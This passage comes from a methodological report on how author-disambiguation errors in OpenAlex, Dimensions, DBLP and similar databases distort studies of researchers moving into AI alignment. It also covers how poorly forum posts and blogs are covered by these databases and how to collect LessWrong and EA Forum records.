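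OpenAlex has tested its profiles against an internal set of 1,400 authors with known papers. In its notes for people who check profiles, OpenAlex reports that the rarity of the name matters most. Three or more shared co-authors are strong evidence that two similar names belong to one person, but one or two are much weaker evidence. About 17% of false merges joined a name with only an initial, such as "D. Sutcliffe", to the fuller name of someone else. East Asian names are harder to match, partly because different names can look the same in the Latin alphabet.

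Most papers missing from a researcher's profile turn up in tiny profiles of one or two works. An analyst can find them by searching for the printed name instead of the author identifier, using several forms of the name ("dana kim", "kim dana", "d kim"). The search should include the lower-quality records that the API leaves out by default, which contain about 22% of the works with a matching name. Each result needs a second piece of evidence, such as an ORCID or several familiar co-authors, especially if only the first initial matches.

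Author identifiers can change. *New OpenAlex Authors Rollout* (Portenoy, July 2023) announced a new disambiguation system that replaced all 127 million existing identifiers. The old identifiers won't work with current data, although OpenAlex keeps them in a separate download.

### What an ORCID can settle

An ORCID should settle who wrote a paper, because researchers register and control their own, but OpenAlex can use one to match a new paper only if a publisher or repository supplied it with that paper. According to OpenAlex's *ORCID*, the share of signatures with an ORCID is about 1 in 20 for works from before 2010, 1 in 13 for the 2010s, 1 in 7 for 2020–2022 and 4 in 10 from 2023 onward.

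Missing ORCIDs make it harder to study people who changed field. Someone who moved into alignment in 2023 may have an ORCID on most of their alignment papers but almost none of their earlier ones. To link the two sets of papers, the software has to use names, co-authors, institutions and topics, and all of these except the name may have changed with the move.

When a new paper has an ORCID that OpenAlex considers reliable, OpenAlex adds the paper to the profile that already has that ORCID, even if the printed name is quite different. This doesn't move the person's older papers. OpenAlex can still merge the profiles of two people with different ORCIDs based on the other signals.

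OpenAlex estimates a 5% error rate in ORCID data, so a researcher with 20 tagged papers would have one wrong tag on average. Sometimes a publisher swaps the ORCIDs of two co-authors or assigns one author's ORCID to all of them. In *ORCID assignment*, Summers found a paper by Abby King of the University of Haifa tagged with the ORCID of a different Abby King, at Stanford. OpenAlex now disregards an ORCID that appears on several authors of one paper, comes from a bulk deposit or belongs to someone with an incompatible name, but these checks might not catch the Abby King error.

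A wrong ORCID can also damage other people's profiles. In 2024 OpenAlex used ORCID records to link 56 million more signatures to ORCIDs. An ORCID record lists a person's papers but doesn't identify which name on each paper is theirs, so OpenAlex had to guess. Priem (2024), in *recent bugs in name disambiguation*, explained that wrong guesses cascaded, because matching a signature to one author means taking it away from another. Later that month, Demes (2024), in *Author profiles update*, reported that OpenAlex had removed at least 5 million wrong name variants from its profiles.

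### The 2026 rebuild

In January 2026, OpenAlex promised to completely rewrite its author disambiguation by the end of March. At its April town hall, it said it had laid the groundwork but had not finished.

One new part was a name parser, a program that works out which part of a printed name is the surname. If a parser mistakes Dana for the surname in "Kim Dana", the signature goes into the wrong block. The new parser was right for 89–93% of 15,000 test names. The team used AI both to build the test set and to write the parser, so this figure partly measures agreement with an AI's answers. The finished parser is ordinary code that always gives the same output for the same name.

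OpenAlex also split about 3.2 million merged profiles whose papers had conflicting ORCIDs. According to its current help page, however, OpenAlex does not split profiles for that reason, because many researchers register more than once and two ORCIDs on a profile are not evidence of two people. Some of the 3.2 million splits may therefore have divided one person's work.

Four repairs were still on the list in April:

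- merging split profiles with the help of ORCID
- splitting and joining profiles by name
- showing the ORCID that the publisher supplied for each signature
- letting researchers correct their own profiles

Users were still finding merged profiles in May. Augustyn (2026), in *Significant errors in author information*, described a paper on metallic alloys by Miaosen Pang. The paper's author profile also held biomedical work and had the ORCID of a proteomics researcher, and the snapshot gave the author's name as Marion Pang. Another user in the same discussion found Tatiana Silva de Oliveira and Thaynara Silva de Oliveira under one identifier. Semantic Scholar's John-and-James rule should prevent merges like these, where the names share a surname and first initial but the first names clearly differ.

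OpenAlex has since completed at least three of the four repairs. It now shows the supplied ORCIDs. In September 2026 it merged profiles that shared an ORCID with a larger profile and moved papers listed in researchers' public ORCID records to their main profiles. Researchers can also claim their profile, upload a CV and add or remove papers, and the changes usually appear within about two days, according to OpenAlex's *Authors*.

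These repairs have not solved the problem. Porter (2026), in *What It Costs to Trust a Source*, tested OpenAlex's release of 14 October against the records of 30 institutions and found that 35% of matched researchers had more than one identifier. Porter works for Digital Science, which makes the competing database Dimensions.

Self-correction also makes data quality uneven. A researcher who has claimed a profile and uploaded a CV may have an almost perfect record, while a colleague who has never heard of OpenAlex may have papers split across three profiles. A difference between their trajectories could come from the quality of their records.

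### How DBLP combines software with manual correction

DBLP relies more on people. Its software matches new signatures to existing author pages and flags suspicious cases, such as two similar names that share co-authors. Staff decide doubtful cases and act on corrections from authors and readers. DBLP tells people with the same name apart by adding a four-digit number, as in "Wei Wang 0001". Papers not yet assigned to any of them stay on a page under the bare name, so an analyst should not treat that page as one person's record.

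This approach works well in computer science. Subramanian and colleagues cite a pairwise F1 of 0.917 for DBLP's own author pages on KISTI, a test set whose names come from DBLP. S2AND scored 0.918 after training on part of the same dataset, and an earlier algorithm scored 0.816. But KISTI dates from 2011, and its names are much less ambiguous than those in some other test sets, so the result is weak evidence of how well DBLP handles the many new authors in machine learning.

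The ACL Anthology, an archive of research on natural language processing, builds its author pages from papers that share an author name, which merges namesakes unless someone steps in. It has recently moved towards ORCID. In *New ORCID iD based author representation*, Post (2026) announced a new system for telling authors apart and asked authors to link an ORCID to their OpenReview profile.

For a researcher who has always worked in computer science, DBLP is a good check on an OpenAlex or Semantic Scholar profile. If DBLP lists 40 papers and OpenAlex lists 25, some of the missing papers are probably in another profile. The check is less useful for someone who came to alignment from biology or economics, because DBLP will have the alignment papers but few of the earlier ones.

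## How identity errors create and hide topic changes

How much a merged or split profile distorts a trajectory depends on which papers are misplaced and when they appeared.

### Merging and splitting in numbers

Ana Silva, an invented researcher, works only on reinforcement learning and publishes five papers between 2021 and 2025. A database adds four alignment papers by another A. Silva to her profile. Alignment now makes up four of her nine papers from those years, or 44%, so a study that counts any share above one third as a topic switch will record a switch she never made.

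Averaging embeddings shrinks this error but doesn't remove it. If reinforcement learning papers have the embedding (4, 1) and alignment papers have (1, 4), the average of the nine papers is about (2.67, 2.33). Its cosine similarity to Silva's earlier work is 0.89 instead of 1. Labelling the whole period by its most common topic would be correct here, but yearly labels might not be. If Silva publishes one paper a year and her namesake publishes all four in 2023, the panel will show a move into alignment in 2023 and a move back in 2024.

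Merging a namesake's papers into a researcher's record creates an apparent topic change only if those papers are spread unevenly over the researcher's career. Uneven spread is probably common because far more people publish now than twenty years ago, so a researcher who started in 2005 has more namesakes today than at the start.

In the discussion that Augustyn began, Jay Pfaffman reported that the profile of Daniel Schwartz, dean of Stanford's education school, also held medical papers by another Dan Schwartz. These were far down the page when Pfaffman sorted by citations, but sorting by date brought up many of them. An analyst who checked only the most-cited papers would miss the error, and the trajectory would wrongly show an education researcher taking up medicine.

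Very large merges are easier to notice than merges of two people, which usually look like one believable career. *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (2026) mentions a "Wang" who seemed to publish 11 papers a day in several disciplines, because the profile combined hundreds of people.

Splitting has the opposite effect. Ortiz, the invented researcher who dropped reinforcement learning for alignment, has six papers on the old topic and four on the new. If the database puts them in two profiles, Ortiz looks like one researcher who stopped publishing and another who just started, and is counted as a newcomer instead of a career changer. Suppose 100 people enter alignment, 40 of them from other fields, and the database splits a quarter of those 40 in this way. The records will show 30 career changers and 70 newcomers, and a funder may conclude that the field depends more on new students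 than it does.

The effect of a split depends on which papers end up in each profile. If each of Ortiz's profiles held three old papers and two new ones, both could show the move, and the only mistake would be counting Ortiz twice. If one profile held only the first alignment paper, the other would still show the move, but with the date of the second alignment paper.

### Topic as evidence of identity

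Databases are especially likely to split a researcher's record into separate profiles where the researcher changes topic, because they use topic to identify people. S2AND, OpenAlex and Dimensions all do this. Dimensions also uses journal, and it leaves two profiles separate when a match is uncertain.

This makes measuring how far people's topics move partly circular, because the database has already used topic to group papers into profiles. In the earlier clustering example, Kim's alignment paper joined her profile because its average distance from her older papers was 0.40 and the threshold was 0.45. A paper on coral ecology would have been further away and might have started a new profile. Profiles that stay whole therefore tend to contain shorter moves. If the analyst measures topic with SPECTER, which S2AND also uses, the same model has already helped to limit the distances being measured.

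In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 researchers change topic. The database wrongly splits the records of 80 of the 800 who stay (10%) and 60 of the 200 who change (30%), giving each of these people two profiles. For the 60, the split falls at the change of topic, so neither profile shows it. The analyst therefore sees a change in 140 of 1,140 profiles, or 12%, although 20% of the researchers changed topic.

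Other evidence can link a researcher's papers after a change of topic. If Kim writes her first alignment paper with old co-authors at the same university, the software will probably still assign it to her profile. A physicist who joins an AI company and starts writing about alignment with new colleagues changes topic, employer and co-authors at once, which leaves less evidence to link the old and new papers. Removing topic from the software would probably make it less accurate, because S2AND lost more accuracy without its embeddings, which represent topic, than without any other single kind of evidence.

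Studies of job mobility face the same difficulty with affiliations. Robinson-Garcia, Sugimoto and colleagues (2018), in *The many faces of mobility*, followed nearly 16 million authors from 2008 to 2015 and found that 3.7% had affiliations in more than one country. Their algorithm used affiliation as evidence of identity, so it was less likely to link two papers by someone who had changed employer, and they concluded that their method underestimates mobility. A comparison with ORCID records, which list jobs, showed that the method had found a majority of the mobile researchers, though it may have missed many.

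The argument applies equally well to topic, but nobody seems to have measured the topical effect. *Author Disambiguation in PubMed* (Lerchenmueller and Sorenson, 2016) came close to the right design. It tested a system called Author-ity on 36,987 scientists with grants from the US National Institutes of Health, and found 99.51% precision and 99.64% recall. Both figures were stable across common and rare surnames, ethnic backgrounds and levels of productivity. The same comparison between scientists who changed topic and those who didn't would measure the circularity.

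Their result also limits how bad the problem can be in that group. Even if the scientists who changed topic wrote only a tenth of the papers, and all the missing papers were theirs, recall for their papers would still be about 96%. But biomedical grant holders probably have better records than most people, and certainly better than a newcomer to alignment who has two preprints.

### Cleaning the data by topic

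Analysts can add a second circular step when they clean the data. Yu, Szymanski and Jia (2021), in *Become a better you*, studied changes of direction among 14,726 physicists. Some names in their data were too common to tell people apart, so they removed authors whose papers covered an unexpectedly wide range of topics. They measured the range by entropy:

H = −Σ xⱼ log xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the share of an author's work on topic j, out of 67 topics in physics. The cutoff was H = 2.5. With natural logarithms, an even spread over n topics gives H = log n, so the cutoff corresponds to an even spread over about 12 topics.

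Someone who divides a career evenly between two topics scores only 0.69 and stays in the sample, so the filter removes few ordinary career changers. But a profile that merges two equally productive specialists in different topics also scores 0.69. The filter removes profiles that combine many people, along with any real person whose work ranged that widely, but keeps the small merges that look most like a change of topic.

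*Quantifying patterns of research interest evolution*, which uses much the same data, argues that name errors don't significantly affect its overall patterns because it covers so many scientists. But a large sample averages out only random errors, not errors that mostly hide topic changes.

Mobility studies suggest which results survive profile errors. *International Scientific Migration and Collaboration Patterns Following a Bibliometrics Line of Investigation* (2012) found that these errors changed the measured share of authors who had spent time abroad but hardly changed the ranking of countries. *The demography of the peripatetic researcher* (2019) repeated its analysis with 7,000 authorship records disambiguated by hand, and its main results held. By analogy, comparing how many physicists and economists enter alignment is probably safer than estimating the percentage of physicists who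 do. Even the comparison fails if one group's profiles are much worse than the other's.

### Porter's comparison of OpenAlex and Dimensions

In a study of October 2026, Porter measured both kinds of error in current data by comparing OpenAlex and Dimensions with the publication lists of 30 institutions, 28 of them in mainly English-speaking research systems. Researchers or their colleagues claim the papers on these lists, unless a researcher chooses to let the software claim them automatically. Porter works for Digital Science, which owns both Dimensions and Symplectic Elements, the software that holds the lists.

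| Measure | OpenAlex | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed works that the institution confirms | 50.4% | 69.6% |
| Attributed works missing from the institution's records | 46.6% | 26.7% |
| Researchers with more than one identifier | 35.1% | 19.6% |
| Authors with more papers than the ORCID benchmark | 39.2% | 12.9% |
| Authors with fewer papers than the ORCID benchmark | 23.3% | 9.9% |
| Identifiers linked to more than 40 institutions | 137,947 | 4,166 |

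An unconfirmed work may still be correctly attributed, because the institution may not have recorded it. Porter has not yet checked a sample by hand to see how many unconfirmed works are misattributed, so the first row doesn't mean that half of OpenAlex's attributions are false. The comparison also covers only journal articles, which leaves out most of what machine learning researchers publish.

The ORCID comparison is better at identifying merges. Porter took authors whose ORCID record and Dimensions profile listed exactly the same papers, and counted the papers in their OpenAlex profiles. Ordinary mistakes should produce too many papers about as often as too few, but merging can only add papers. Among 176,699 such authors, OpenAlex had too many far more often than too few, with an average net excess of about four papers. Porter also tested Dimensions on 80,256 authors for whom ORCID and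 OpenAlex agreed. The Dimensions errors were nearly balanced, with an average net excess of 0.24 papers.

The imbalance in OpenAlex's errors matters more than the gap between 39.2% and 12.9%, because the two groups contain different people. Dimensions also uses ORCID records to build its profiles, which may help those profiles match the records. Both tests require an ORCID record with more than five papers, so they exclude most people at the start of their careers.

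Profiles with a single paper explain little of the splitting. When Porter counted only researchers with at least two identifiers that each held more than one paper, the rates fell slightly, to 32.8% and 18.7%. OpenAlex split more researchers than Dimensions at every one of the 30 institutions.

The results for new papers matter most to anyone looking for recent moves into alignment. Porter selected identifiers with at least five works, at least 80% of them confirmed by the institution, and tracked the works each database added to them between October 2025 and September 2026. Dimensions added 189,718 works to its selected identifiers, and OpenAlex assigned 79% of those works to the same researcher. OpenAlex added 112,830 works to its own, and Dimensions assigned 96% of those to the same researcher.

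Of the works that OpenAlex failed to assign correctly by this test, only 8% were absent from the database, while 66% were under identifiers created in or after November 2025. Of those identifiers, 93% held three works or fewer. If Dimensions is right about who wrote the new works, about 14% of them (66% of the missing 21%) went to a new identifier. An analyst who follows Kim's known identifier has roughly a one in seven chance of missing her next paper for this reason alone. If that paper is her first on alignment, the analyst will miss her entry into the field or date it too late. Porter does not compare the topics of the misplaced papers with those of the researchers' earlier work, which would have tested the circularity directly.

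Digital Science has a commercial interest in these results, and its event page, *Who wrote what?*, promotes the study together with a coming update to Dimensions. The data may also be biased. Some institutions import records from Dimensions into Elements, where researchers can claim papers automatically by their Dimensions identifier, but Elements doesn't use OpenAlex as a source. This difference could raise the share of Dimensions' works that institutions confirm. It can't explain the identifiers with more than 40 institutions, because Porter counted those without using the institutions' lists. Porter has also published the code, so others can repeat the tests.

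### Two other tests of OpenAlex

Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, found much less splitting. They sampled 900 researchers each from China, the United States and Europe, and used a language model with web search to work out who had written what. In OpenAlex, 87 of the Chinese researchers had several identifiers and 72 had none, compared with 54 and 108 of the Americans.

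Zhao and Chen's rate of 87 in 900, about 10%, is far below Porter's 35.1%, but the two studies covered different amounts of each person's work. Zhao and Chen covered only five years, and only papers in leading journals on which the person was the corresponding author. A third of their sample had fewer than three such papers, so there was little to split between profiles. Porter's institutional lists cover whole careers, including the changes of employer and subject where profiles tend to split. Porter's figure is probably the better guide for a study of career changers.

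Zhao and Chen also found that OpenAlex and Web of Science, a commercial citation database, gave different publication years for 162 of 463 papers, or 35%. They checked other sources and judged Web of Science to be right. Some of these papers may have appeared online in one year and in a journal issue the next. Even so, a profile with no identity errors can give the wrong year for a topic change.

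Zhou and Sun (2024), in *Evaluating authorship disambiguation quality through anomaly analysis on researchers' career transition*, looked for implausible careers. In biomedicine the last author usually heads the laboratory, so few people should be last author in the year of their first paper. But of the 5.8 million biomedical authors in OpenAlex who first published after 1999 and had been last author at least once, about 62% had been last author in their first year. Many of these are probably splits, in which a senior researcher's later papers form a new profile that seems to belong to a beginner.

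The rate was higher where the software had less data for identifying people. Among people who became last author within five years, it was above 80% for those without affiliation data and about 60% for those with it. It was above 70% for people without an ORCID and about 40% for people with one. A rate of 40% even with an ORCID suggests that some of the cases are real, perhaps in specialties with different customs about author order. People who register an ORCID may also have more conventional careers, which could explain part of the difference. The test is therefore better for flagging possible errors than for estimating how common they are.

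If a person's first recorded paper is on alignment and they are its last author, the analyst should look for older papers in another profile. This doesn't work in areas such as mathematics, where papers often list authors alphabetically.

### Identifiers that change

An analyst can also lose track of people when the database changes their identifiers. When OpenAlex replaced all its author identifiers in July 2023, Portenoy warned that updating the works would take four or five days, and that some works would still have invalid author identifiers during that time. A download from that week could therefore contain both valid and invalid identifiers.

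The change improved the data, according to Leiden Madtrics' *An update on the Scholars on Twitter dataset*. The number of authors fell from 127 million to 92 million, largely because fewer researchers were split across several identifiers. But the change also broke a dataset that linked researchers' Twitter accounts to their OpenAlex identifiers. The dataset's creators had lost access to Twitter's data and could not repeat the original matching, so they compared OpenAlex snapshots from 2022 and 2024. They linked an old identifier to a new one if the two shared a publication and a name. This recovered 432,417 identifiers, or 88%.

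The same method can make an old list of alignment researchers usable again, but it can cause errors in a study of topic change. If the new system has split someone's papers between two profiles, matching one shared paper may find only one of them. The analyst should match every paper on the old list and count the new identifiers found for each researcher.

Mismatches appeared again after the Walden rewrite. In November, Iremonger (2025) reported in *Walden author IDs in works no longer match author IDs in authors* that only 30% of the author identifiers in OpenAlex's works matched an entry in its authors table, down from 98.9%. Another user, Tijmen Altena, replied that Walden had brought back old identifiers and that a correction seemed to be on the way. An analyst who joined the two tables that month and dropped the unmatched rows would have lost most of the links between people and papers.

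A program can detect outdated OpenAlex author identifiers by their number. According to OpenAlex, identifiers issued since July 2023 have a number above 5,000,000,000, so any lower number is out of date. Two identifiers pass this check but don't belong to anyone. A9999999999 collects signatures that OpenAlex couldn't process and the works of people who asked it to remove their profile, and A5317838346 stands for deleted authors. A program that treats either as a person will produce a false trajectory.

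### A repair procedure

To freeze the data, the analyst keeps a copy of the release and saves the DOIs of each researcher's papers and the names printed on them, because the author identifier may stop working. *New data release of OAL curations stemming from the OpenBIB project* (bibliometrie.info, 2026) describes another option, the OPENBIB dataset. It uses the OpenAlex snapshot of July 2025, from before Walden, and has its own author disambiguation. The snapshot is too old to show anyone who entered alignment in 2026.

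**Split profiles should be joined by ORCID first.** *Beyond coauthorship* automatically merged OpenAlex profiles that shared an ORCID, making several thousand merges. It also found one researcher, Lijun Sun, spread over five identifiers, and now uses that case to test the software after each change. For people without an ORCID, the analyst has to search for the printed name.

ORCID is less reliable for excluding papers. *Where Do Your Citations Come From?* (2026) describes a citation tool that keeps only works found in both ORCID and OpenAlex if ORCID covers at least 70% of a researcher's works. Below 70%, it keeps everything and flags papers from institutions where the researcher has never worked. The first rule could erase a change of topic. Suppose Ortiz wrote five papers on reinforcement learning and then 15 on alignment, but lists only the alignment papers in ORCID. Coverage is 75%,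 so the tool deletes the first five, and Ortiz seems to have worked on alignment from the start. When measuring topic changes, it's better to mark papers missing from ORCID as unconfirmed and keep them until someone has checked them.

Software can correct some ORCIDs that are attached to the wrong co-author. In *Measuring Research Information Citizenship Across ORCID Practice* (2021), Porter compared the name in the ORCID record with the names on the paper, and moved the ORCID to another author if the match was better than 90%.

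**Implausible profiles can reveal identity errors.** Porter treats any identifier with more than 40 institutions as a merge of several people, and uses 20 as a stricter limit. These limits will catch only gross errors, because a merge of two people might have four institutions. Missing affiliations also make the institution count too low, especially for recent papers. An analyst with only a few hundred researchers can flag anyone who seems to work in two unrelated places in the same year. If two of a researcher's supposed identifiers appear on the same paper, one of them must belong to somebody else, often a co-author with the same surname.

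Requiring databases to agree seems to avoid much of this work. In *More Papers, Not More Output*, Leibel (2026) kept only researchers whose OpenAlex identifier matched exactly one identifier in Scopus, a commercial database, and vice versa, and whose first year of publication was the same in both. The papers found in both profiles also had to make up at least 90% of each profile, or all but one of its papers. This left more than 200,000 researchers, enough to study how much people publish early in their careers.

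The filter may miss careers that are split at a change of topic. Scopus has also used subject areas to recognise people, so both databases may split a career at the same point. Each half would then match its counterpart in the other database and pass all three tests. Agreement between the databases is good evidence against a merge that only one of them has made, but much weaker evidence that a profile is complete.

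A reviewer should check every apparent large move by hand, opening the papers on both sides of the change and looking for something that connects them, such as a shared email address, personal website, CV or co-author. Porter estimates five minutes to investigate a doubtful attribution, though nobody has measured this. At that rate, checking four papers for each of 100 apparent movers would take about 33 hours.

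Checking only the apparent moves would bias the count downward. Suppose 65 people in a sample really moved. The data show 60 moves, but 15 of these are false moves created by merged profiles, and split profiles hide another 20 real ones. A reviewer who only removes the false moves will report 45, which is further from the truth than the original 60. So the review also has to check whether profiles that stop abruptly belong to the same people as profiles that begin with an alignment paper.

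Some cases will stay unresolved. *Beyond coauthorship* examined prolific authors with the same name and found 164 suspected splits, but merged only the 14 clearest. Under looser rules, real namesakes at the same institution looked the same as one person with two profiles. The analyst can run the study with the doubtful profiles joined and again with them separate, and report both results. When deciding which cases are doubtful, the reviewer should not treat a difference in topic as evidence of two people, because that would repeat the software's mistake.

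## Forum posts and lab blogs missing from the databases

Databases collect few posts from forums or company blogs, so even a profile with no identity errors can be incomplete. The coverage gap is the share of a researcher's public works missing from the database.

Suppose Kim has written eight reinforcement learning papers, four alignment papers and 18 forum posts on alignment. Five of the posts only announce or summarise her papers, so she has 25 distinct works. The database has 11 of them: seven of the reinforcement learning papers and all four alignment papers. Her coverage gap is 14 in 25, or 56%. Counting those five posts as separate works would raise it to 19 in 30, or 63%.

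The database lacks 13 of her 17 works on alignment but only one of her eight on reinforcement learning. Alignment therefore makes up 36% of her works in the database, compared with 68% of all her distinct works.

### How much the databases miss

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, collected alignment writing from across the web and counted it by source.

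| Source | Items |
|---|---|
| Alignment Forum | 2,138 |
| Blogs and personal websites | 1,326 |
| arXiv | 707 |
| Public wikis | 582 |
| Transcripts of talks and interviews | 494 |
| Newsletter summaries of articles | 420 |
| Reports and articles outside arXiv | 372 |
| Books | 23 |

They also collected 28,259 LessWrong posts as a baseline for comparison, without treating them as alignment research.

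arXiv papers make up only 12% of the items in this table, but that figure exaggerates the gap between papers and forum posts. The number of arXiv papers seemed to fall after 2019 while the number of forum posts kept rising. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, the forum version of the paper, attributes this apparent drop to the team having taken most of the papers from reading lists that nobody had updated since 2020.

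To find the missing papers, they trained a classifier on embeddings and ran it on arXiv's artificial intelligence category, which added 4,621 papers. Including those raises arXiv's share to 50%, which is probably too high because many of them may be ordinary AI research. In a test, the classifier scored a random alignment paper above a random paper from an alignment paper's reference list only 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The true share in 2022 was probably between 12% and 50%, depending on how broadly one defines alignment.

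About a fifth of the blog items (278) come from Qualia Computing, a blog mostly about consciousness. Ten come from the blog of DeepMind's safety team, and none come from OpenAI or Anthropic blogs.

Kirchner and colleagues found that theoretical work tended to appear on the Alignment Forum and applied work on arXiv. A publication database will therefore miss more of the output of a researcher who writes about the foundations of agency than of an equally productive one who trains models.

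An AI safety bibliography from 2020 gives a similar impression. Of its 358 web items, 161 (45%) were forum posts: 106 from the Alignment Forum, 38 from LessWrong and 17 from the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, which belongs to a movement that treats AI risk as one of its main causes. But its compilers said they chose web items more or less at random as they came across them, so the 45% is not an estimate for AI safety web items in general.

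Both counts are now out of date. A more recent count comes from *lesswrong 260509*, a copy of the public posts on LessWrong that one user downloaded in May 2026. It contains 45,933 posts by 6,581 accounts, about 1.6 times as many posts as Kirchner and colleagues found, though the two collections may have had different inclusion rules. The posts cover every subject on the site, and there is no way to tell from the data which are also on the Alignment Forum, so the copy can't be used to update the figure of 2,138.

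The posts are also short, with a median of 577 words. Counting each one as a paper would make an active forum member look far more productive than someone who writes only papers. It is better to report papers and posts separately, or to set a minimum length for posts.

A large review of technical AI safety research combined papers and posts for the year to 30 November 2025. According to its *Methodology*, the reviewers collected arXiv papers that mention AI alignment, AI safety or steerability, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, every Alignment Forum post and every LessWrong post about AI. They found 3,300 candidate links and used about 800. Automated collection missed many relevant items, and filtering with a language model left systematic gaps, so they went through the filtered links by hand. They warn that a paper or researcher missing from the review is not strong evidence that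 the work is irrelevant. Nobody seems to have published an update to the 2022 split between papers and posts.

### What the databases index today

Google Scholar comes closest to covering forums. Its *Publisher Support* page lists papers, theses, preprints, abstracts and technical reports as the material it indexes. Forum posts aren't on the list, but Google Scholar indexes some. Slattery (2022), in *Google Scholar is now listing (some) EA Forum posts*, noticed some in search results with the wrong titles. A search limited to the EA Forum returned about 48 pages at the time, a tiny part of the site.

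Google Scholar probably got the titles wrong because it takes a page's title, author and date from tags in the page's code, and infers them if the tags are missing. The pseudonymous writer gwern, commenting on the 2023 post *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum*, listed the dozen or so tags that had got gwern.net into Google Scholar. More recently, a LessWrong user, Yalvacer, complained that the forums still had no citation tool. Users who replied supported adding one, but pointed out that the author list would sometimes contain usernames instead of real names.

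Authors can also get their own work into Google Scholar. Its *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters* advise them to upload a paper to their website as a PDF and link to it from their publications page. So one researcher's report may appear in Google Scholar while a colleague's equally substantial post does not, only because the first researcher made a PDF.

LessWrong and Alignment Forum posts normally have no DOI and are not in a repository, so they have no regular way into OpenAlex, although OpenAlex also takes some public information from the web. Some science blogs do have a regular way in, through Rogue Scholar, an archive that gives posts DOIs. The archive held 47,385 posts from 184 blogs, according to Front Matter's *Rogue Scholar Newsletter October 2025* (2025). It now assigns subjects with a method taken partly from OpenAlex (Front Matter, *Rogue Scholar is improving subject classification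 (Version 3)*, 2026). A researcher whose personal blog is in this archive may have better coverage than one who writes only on LessWrong.

Semantic Scholar collects papers, some of them from web crawls, according to *About Semantic Scholar*. These crawls may pick up a report posted online as a PDF but are unlikely to pick up a forum thread.

There seems to be no current count of forum posts in any of the three databases, but an analyst can easily make one for a particular study by taking a random sample of perhaps 200 posts by the researchers being studied and searching for each title. Any match needs checking, because the database may have a paper with the same title instead of the post.

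### Putting posts on arXiv

Authors could close the gap by putting their best posts on arXiv. Supporters argue that this makes the work easier to find, brings in readers from outside the forums, lets citations accumulate and establishes who had an idea first. Machine learning researchers can also cite a preprint with less embarrassment than a forum post. People who write evidence summaries for governments and companies often search only indexed publications, so they may never see a post.

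Opponents of turning forum posts into papers mostly point to the work involved. One author spent less than 20 hours writing a forum post and then logged 89 hours turning it into a paper, and a co-author spent perhaps 20 to 60 more. Others find a web page easier to search and read than a PDF, and some avoid publicising work that might speed up AI development.

arXiv may also refuse. It rejected a well-regarded analysis of how small neural networks suddenly learn to generalise when the author submitted it as a printed web page, and again after the author had it properly typeset. The same thing happened to a long series of posts on AI designs that resemble the brain, which went on another repository instead. On the other hand, several researchers without university posts have put alignment papers on arXiv with no trouble at all. Some safety researchers want the bar to stay high, and one suggested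 that a post which took less than 300 hours of work probably shouldn't go there.

Most of this debate predates arXiv's recent rules on position papers, endorsements and monthly submissions. These rules make it harder for forum writers to move a backlog of posts to arXiv, so preprints are unlikely to close the gap. The rules also bias the sample of posts that do become preprints toward experiments and authors with academic colleagues.

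*An Alignment Journal* announces plans for a peer-reviewed journal, partly because forums and preprint servers don't certify quality or provide institutional legitimacy. If the journal registers DOIs, some researchers who have posted theory for years may appear in OpenAlex as alignment authors for the first time, and an analyst who uses only that database will mistake them for newcomers.

### Collecting forum records

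The quickest way to get forum records is to download an existing collection. *lesswrong 260509* includes 906,338 comments, and *eaforum 260506* is a matching copy of the EA Forum. StampyAI's *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, the successor to the Kirchner collection, combines selected forum posts with papers, blogs and video transcripts. Every item has the same basic fields, including title, authors, text and date. Volunteers maintain the dataset, and the published copy is out of date.

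Researchers who need newer posts can get them from the forums' own servers. LessWrong has an API with separate requests for posts, comments, users, tags and searches, which returns up to 100 items per list. Both LessWrong and the EA Forum also accept queries in GraphQL, a language in which a program names the fields it wants. *GraphQL tutorial for LessWrong and Effective Altruism Forum* explains how to write them, although its author says parts are now out of date. Some information can't be retrieved this way, such as which of one user's comments reply to another user. Researchers can find it in a downloaded copy, which records the comment each reply belongs to.

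The description of *lesswrong 260509* shows which fields are available, as does *lesspub_schema*, software that reads posts from LessWrong.

| Information | Field | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Account | `_id`, `username`, `displayName` | names can change, so the analyst should store the `_id` |
| Co-authors | none in *lesswrong 260509* | all authors but one lose the post |
| Date | `postedAt` | some dates are wrong |
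| Edits | `modifiedAt` | gives the time of a change but not its content |
| Link to another site | `url` | only link posts have one |
| Cross-post | `fmCrosspost` | covers the partner forum, not personal blogs |
| Tags | none in *lesswrong 260509* | users may add a tag long after the post appeared |

According to Kirchner and colleagues, most users couldn't add a co-author to a post until 2019, and many didn't know about the feature even after that, so older joint posts may name the other authors only in the text. For posts that matter to the result, such as someone's first on alignment, the analyst should check the opening lines and the acknowledgements for unlisted co-authors.

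`createdAt` is when the record began, possibly as a private draft, and `postedAt` is when the post appeared, so `postedAt` is the one to use. It is sometimes wrong, though. The earliest post in *lesswrong 260509* is dated 1 January 2005, before LessWrong existed, and one EA Forum post is dated 1972. The Alignment Forum opened in 2018 but contains older posts, so a post that is there now may not have been there when it was written. In *lesswrong 260509*, 3.3% of posts have no author, and some older posts lost their author information when LessWrong imported them.

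**Edits.** Authors can rewrite a post at any time, and a download contains only the text as it stood on the day of the download. If Kim added three paragraphs on alignment in 2024 to a 2020 post about robotics, the data will include an alignment post dated 2020. The Internet Archive, which saves dated copies of web pages, may have the earlier version.

Tags make alignment posts easy to find, but choosing posts by tag can hide a researcher's change of topic. StampyAI keeps only LessWrong posts with certain tags, and its software can mark posts as invalid if they don't meet the current requirements. This suits a library of alignment research, but in a study of topic change it would remove everything a researcher posted on other subjects. Someone who had moved from economics to alignment on LessWrong would seem to have written about alignment from the start. An analyst can avoid this by choosing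 the people first, collecting everything they posted, and classifying it afterwards.

*lesswrong 260509* leaves out "shortform" posts, informal notes that LessWrong keeps apart from ordinary posts. Yalvacer's complaint about citations was one of these. The dataset does include comments on ordinary posts, written by 22,139 accounts, more than three times as many as have written a post. Comments are too short to count as works, with a median length of 60 words. But a series of detailed comments on alignment posts is evidence that someone was following the subject, and the analyst can record it separately.

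### Lab blogs, and papers without a human author

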